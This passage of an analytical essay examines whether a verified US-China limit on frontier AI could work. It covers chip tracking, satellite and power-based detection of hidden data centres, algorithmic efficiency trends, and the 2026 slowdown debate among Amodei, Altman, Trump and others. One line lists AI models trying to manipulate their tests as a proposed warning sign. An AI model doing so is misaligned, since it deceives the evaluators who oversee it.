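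Scher and his co-authors want worldwide coverage because partial limits would gain little time. In late 2025 they estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a deal between only the two countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. They think the full agreement would work technically if governments adopted it at once. They say the political will for it does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

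### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to control, because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and three firms make the high-speed memory. Inspectors at a handful of plants could track each new chip to a registered data centre.

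Once chips are in a registered data centre, inspectors have several ways to see how operators use them. Cameras can show whether anyone has moved or altered the hardware, and meters can measure power and network traffic. Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared training job to check whether the records are accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms by comparing design documents with the actual building, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear plants. An implausible declaration would also be a warning sign, for example if a large AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

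The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Further work could probably identify more owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. In the worst case, that is enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each.

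Whether anyone could find such a site depends on its size. The first three columns below draw on Koopmanschap and Barten and on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Sizes are in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Chips | Power draw | What shows from outside | Time to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit |
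|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 9 months |

Satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that. Small sites are also hard to find from electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site.

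The last column shows why MIRI's draft sets its limit at 16 chips, which would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 chips is too small for a satellite to recognise but could reach that total in a month.

A government that tried to hide a site could do better than the table implies. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest would be difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could generate the electricity covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip site on the seabed is technically feasible only under demanding conditions, and that maintenance trips and underwater microphones might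 reveal it. A site in an old mine would be easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the construction as mining.

Spies and whistleblowers matter most in these cases, because a secret site still needs staff. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, and if so, they have good reason to keep that secret.

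The breakout model depends on how many months inspectors take to find a site, which none of these estimates gives. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be for inspectors to find it. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which they say could stop a treaty before the technical limits do. Inspectors who can enter any large building will also learn other secrets there. This trade-off between verification and secrecy limited earlier arms control and helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

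### What would be hard to see

Better algorithms create the most serious gap. Scher and his co-authors use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a dangerous model that would take 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and fewer than 140 in six. A cheater's site would shrink from one that a satellite could hardly miss to the size of a shipping container, making it harder to find even if inspectors were as good at their jobs as before.

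Chips are also becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continue, the electricity needed for a given ability will fall almost fivefold each year.

Average rates of progress also don't show sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of normal progress at once. A similar advance could make a sound treaty unsafe with little warning.

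In its draft, MIRI therefore restricts research as well as computing, a step it admits is controversial and normally a bad idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 kinds of mechanism for checking such a ban, but takes no position on which research to forbid. According to MIRI's draft, checking is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect those who report violations.

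Detecting a secret AI project may be getting harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If so, a secret project will need fewer researchers, leaving fewer people who might reveal it.

So time matters more to this claim than to most. A limit that inspectors could verify in 2026 might be unverifiable by 2030, but that would not make the pessimists right about 2026. A treaty that slowed research would also keep its own inspections effective for longer, which is a reason not to assume the threefold trend will continue indefinitely.

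### Does calling a treaty impossible prevent one?

Clare also called it harmful to spread the idea that cooperation on AI is fanciful. Other critics have gone further and accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he describes. They draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that governments failed to deal with the great threats of the twentieth century because they came to see those threats as matters of national security rather than dangers to humanity as a whole.

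The mechanism is plausible. If officials believe that no treaty can work, they won't pay for research into inspections or send anyone to negotiate, and the lack of a treaty then seems to confirm their belief. But people make this charge far more often than they test it. Three kinds of evidence would help:

- **Records of decisions.** Minutes or memoirs might show that a government dropped a proposal because its advisers called it unworkable, when it had otherwise been willing to try.
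- **Timing.** Money and staff for verification should fall after pessimism spreads. If they fell beforehand, the pessimism was probably an excuse.
- **Comparison.** Of two proposals that are about equally difficult, the one that experts dismiss should attract less effort.

The records will stay secret for years, and the public evidence is mixed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, but the timing doesn't show that he persuaded anyone, or that the commission would otherwise have favoured a treaty.

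Research into verification meanwhile grew. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare date from 2025. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. The word "fanciful" did not end the discussion among researchers, though they would not be the ones negotiating.

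Donald Trump, the most powerful opponent of a limit, also objects for a reason other than feasibility. He says a slowdown would help China, which is a claim about whether a limit is desirable. Proof that inspectors could catch every violation might not change his mind.

Even good evidence for the charge would not settle whether a verified limit on advanced AI is possible. A discouraging claim can be true, and a government that wrongly trusted a treaty could lose its lead to a rival that cheated.

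### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

The question became urgent in September, when leaders of AI companies began asking for a slower pace. In his essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, the industry in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

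Two days after Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, Trump rejected the idea, telling journalists at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that European governments had said halting AI was not an option. In early October, a week after his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump again rejected working with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He preferred a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

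Beijing was just as suspicious. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei wanted China's cooperation, but he also wanted to slow its progress and deny it advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to accept second place and stop trying to catch up. Others in Beijing were more open. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing.

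Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, takes this objection seriously and argues that China will never agree to a pace that keeps it permanently behind. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's AI progress, and to give it up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. Such a threat may not make Beijing less suspicious of containment.

Altman was the most optimistic, but the terms he gave for his "one-page document" in the interview Ma reported are demanding. They include rules on development and testing, standards to meet "before anyone proceeds", and oversight by both countries or an international body to stop either country from running away with the technology. These terms amount to a treaty with verification. One page could hold its principles, but not the chip registers, inspection rights and thresholds needed to make it work. Nothing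 governments have done since suggests that agreeing to all this would be easy.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to help run the international effort against money laundering, offers a way around the distrust. In the article already mentioned, she accepts that perfect verification is impossible and that the two countries won't agree on a speed limit. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models trying to manipulate their tests. When the signs appeared, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

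In the breakout model, her plan mainly shortens R, because governments would not have to negotiate a response in the middle of a crisis. It shortens D less, because most of her warning signs would appear inside a laboratory, where a rival can't see them. She acknowledges that evaluators inside companies solve the problem for the company but not for Washington and Beijing.

Many specialists would accept something weaker than a verified limit. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had already called a grand bargain unrealistic. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that the presidents only needed to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expected little global cooperation before a major incident.

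By the end of November Amodei had sharpened his position in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but still asked for a slower pace and for coordination with China. These positions are consistent, since each party gives up less under a speed limit than under a halt. But a speed limit needs almost the same inspectors, because a government has to know whether its rival is really going slowly, just as it would have to know whether its rival had stopped. If distrust makes a verified pause infeasible, it is also a reason to doubt that verified pacing is feasible.

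Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objected from the other side in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down only in America cannot be enough. Amodei proposes, among other things, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He would pause as soon as possible, try very hard for an international deal, and resume only if China seemed determined to race.

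Public opinion leans towards slower AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll from early October in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. But wanting slower progress doesn't imply support for Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which the poll didn't cover.

### What two and a half years can show

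Aschenbrenner's claim has held up so far. No country has accepted a verified limit on AI, and both presidents' governments are suspicious of the proposal. The agreements they did reach cover talks, an incident channel and human control of nuclear weapons. These are all less demanding than a verified limit, so they don't contradict his claim.

They don't count much in his favour either, because events have not tested his reasoning. He described a world in which both governments take the danger seriously but also see the prize, so neither can trust the other to hold back. In 2026 Trump saw the prize but compared the danger to a hoax. If a treaty fails because one president doesn't want it, we learn nothing about whether it would have collapsed through cheating. Southwood described this difficulty with people who never try, and it applies here more than anywhere else in AI diplomacy.

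Nobody has observed the two quantities that decide the breakout model, either: how long a state would need to turn a secret lead in AI into a decisive one, and how long inspectors would need to find the site. Spy agencies may have private estimates of the inspection time. The time needed to gain a decisive lead depends on what superintelligence could do, which forecasters can't learn from the history of missiles.

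Governments and researchers could gather some evidence well before any treaty. If each government let the other's inspectors monitor a single declared data centre, both would learn how much the visits reveal and whether the meters can be made to give false readings. A research group could also, with permission, hide a few thousand chips and time how long it takes others to find them, which wouldn't require China's consent. Either result would advance the debate more than further essays would.
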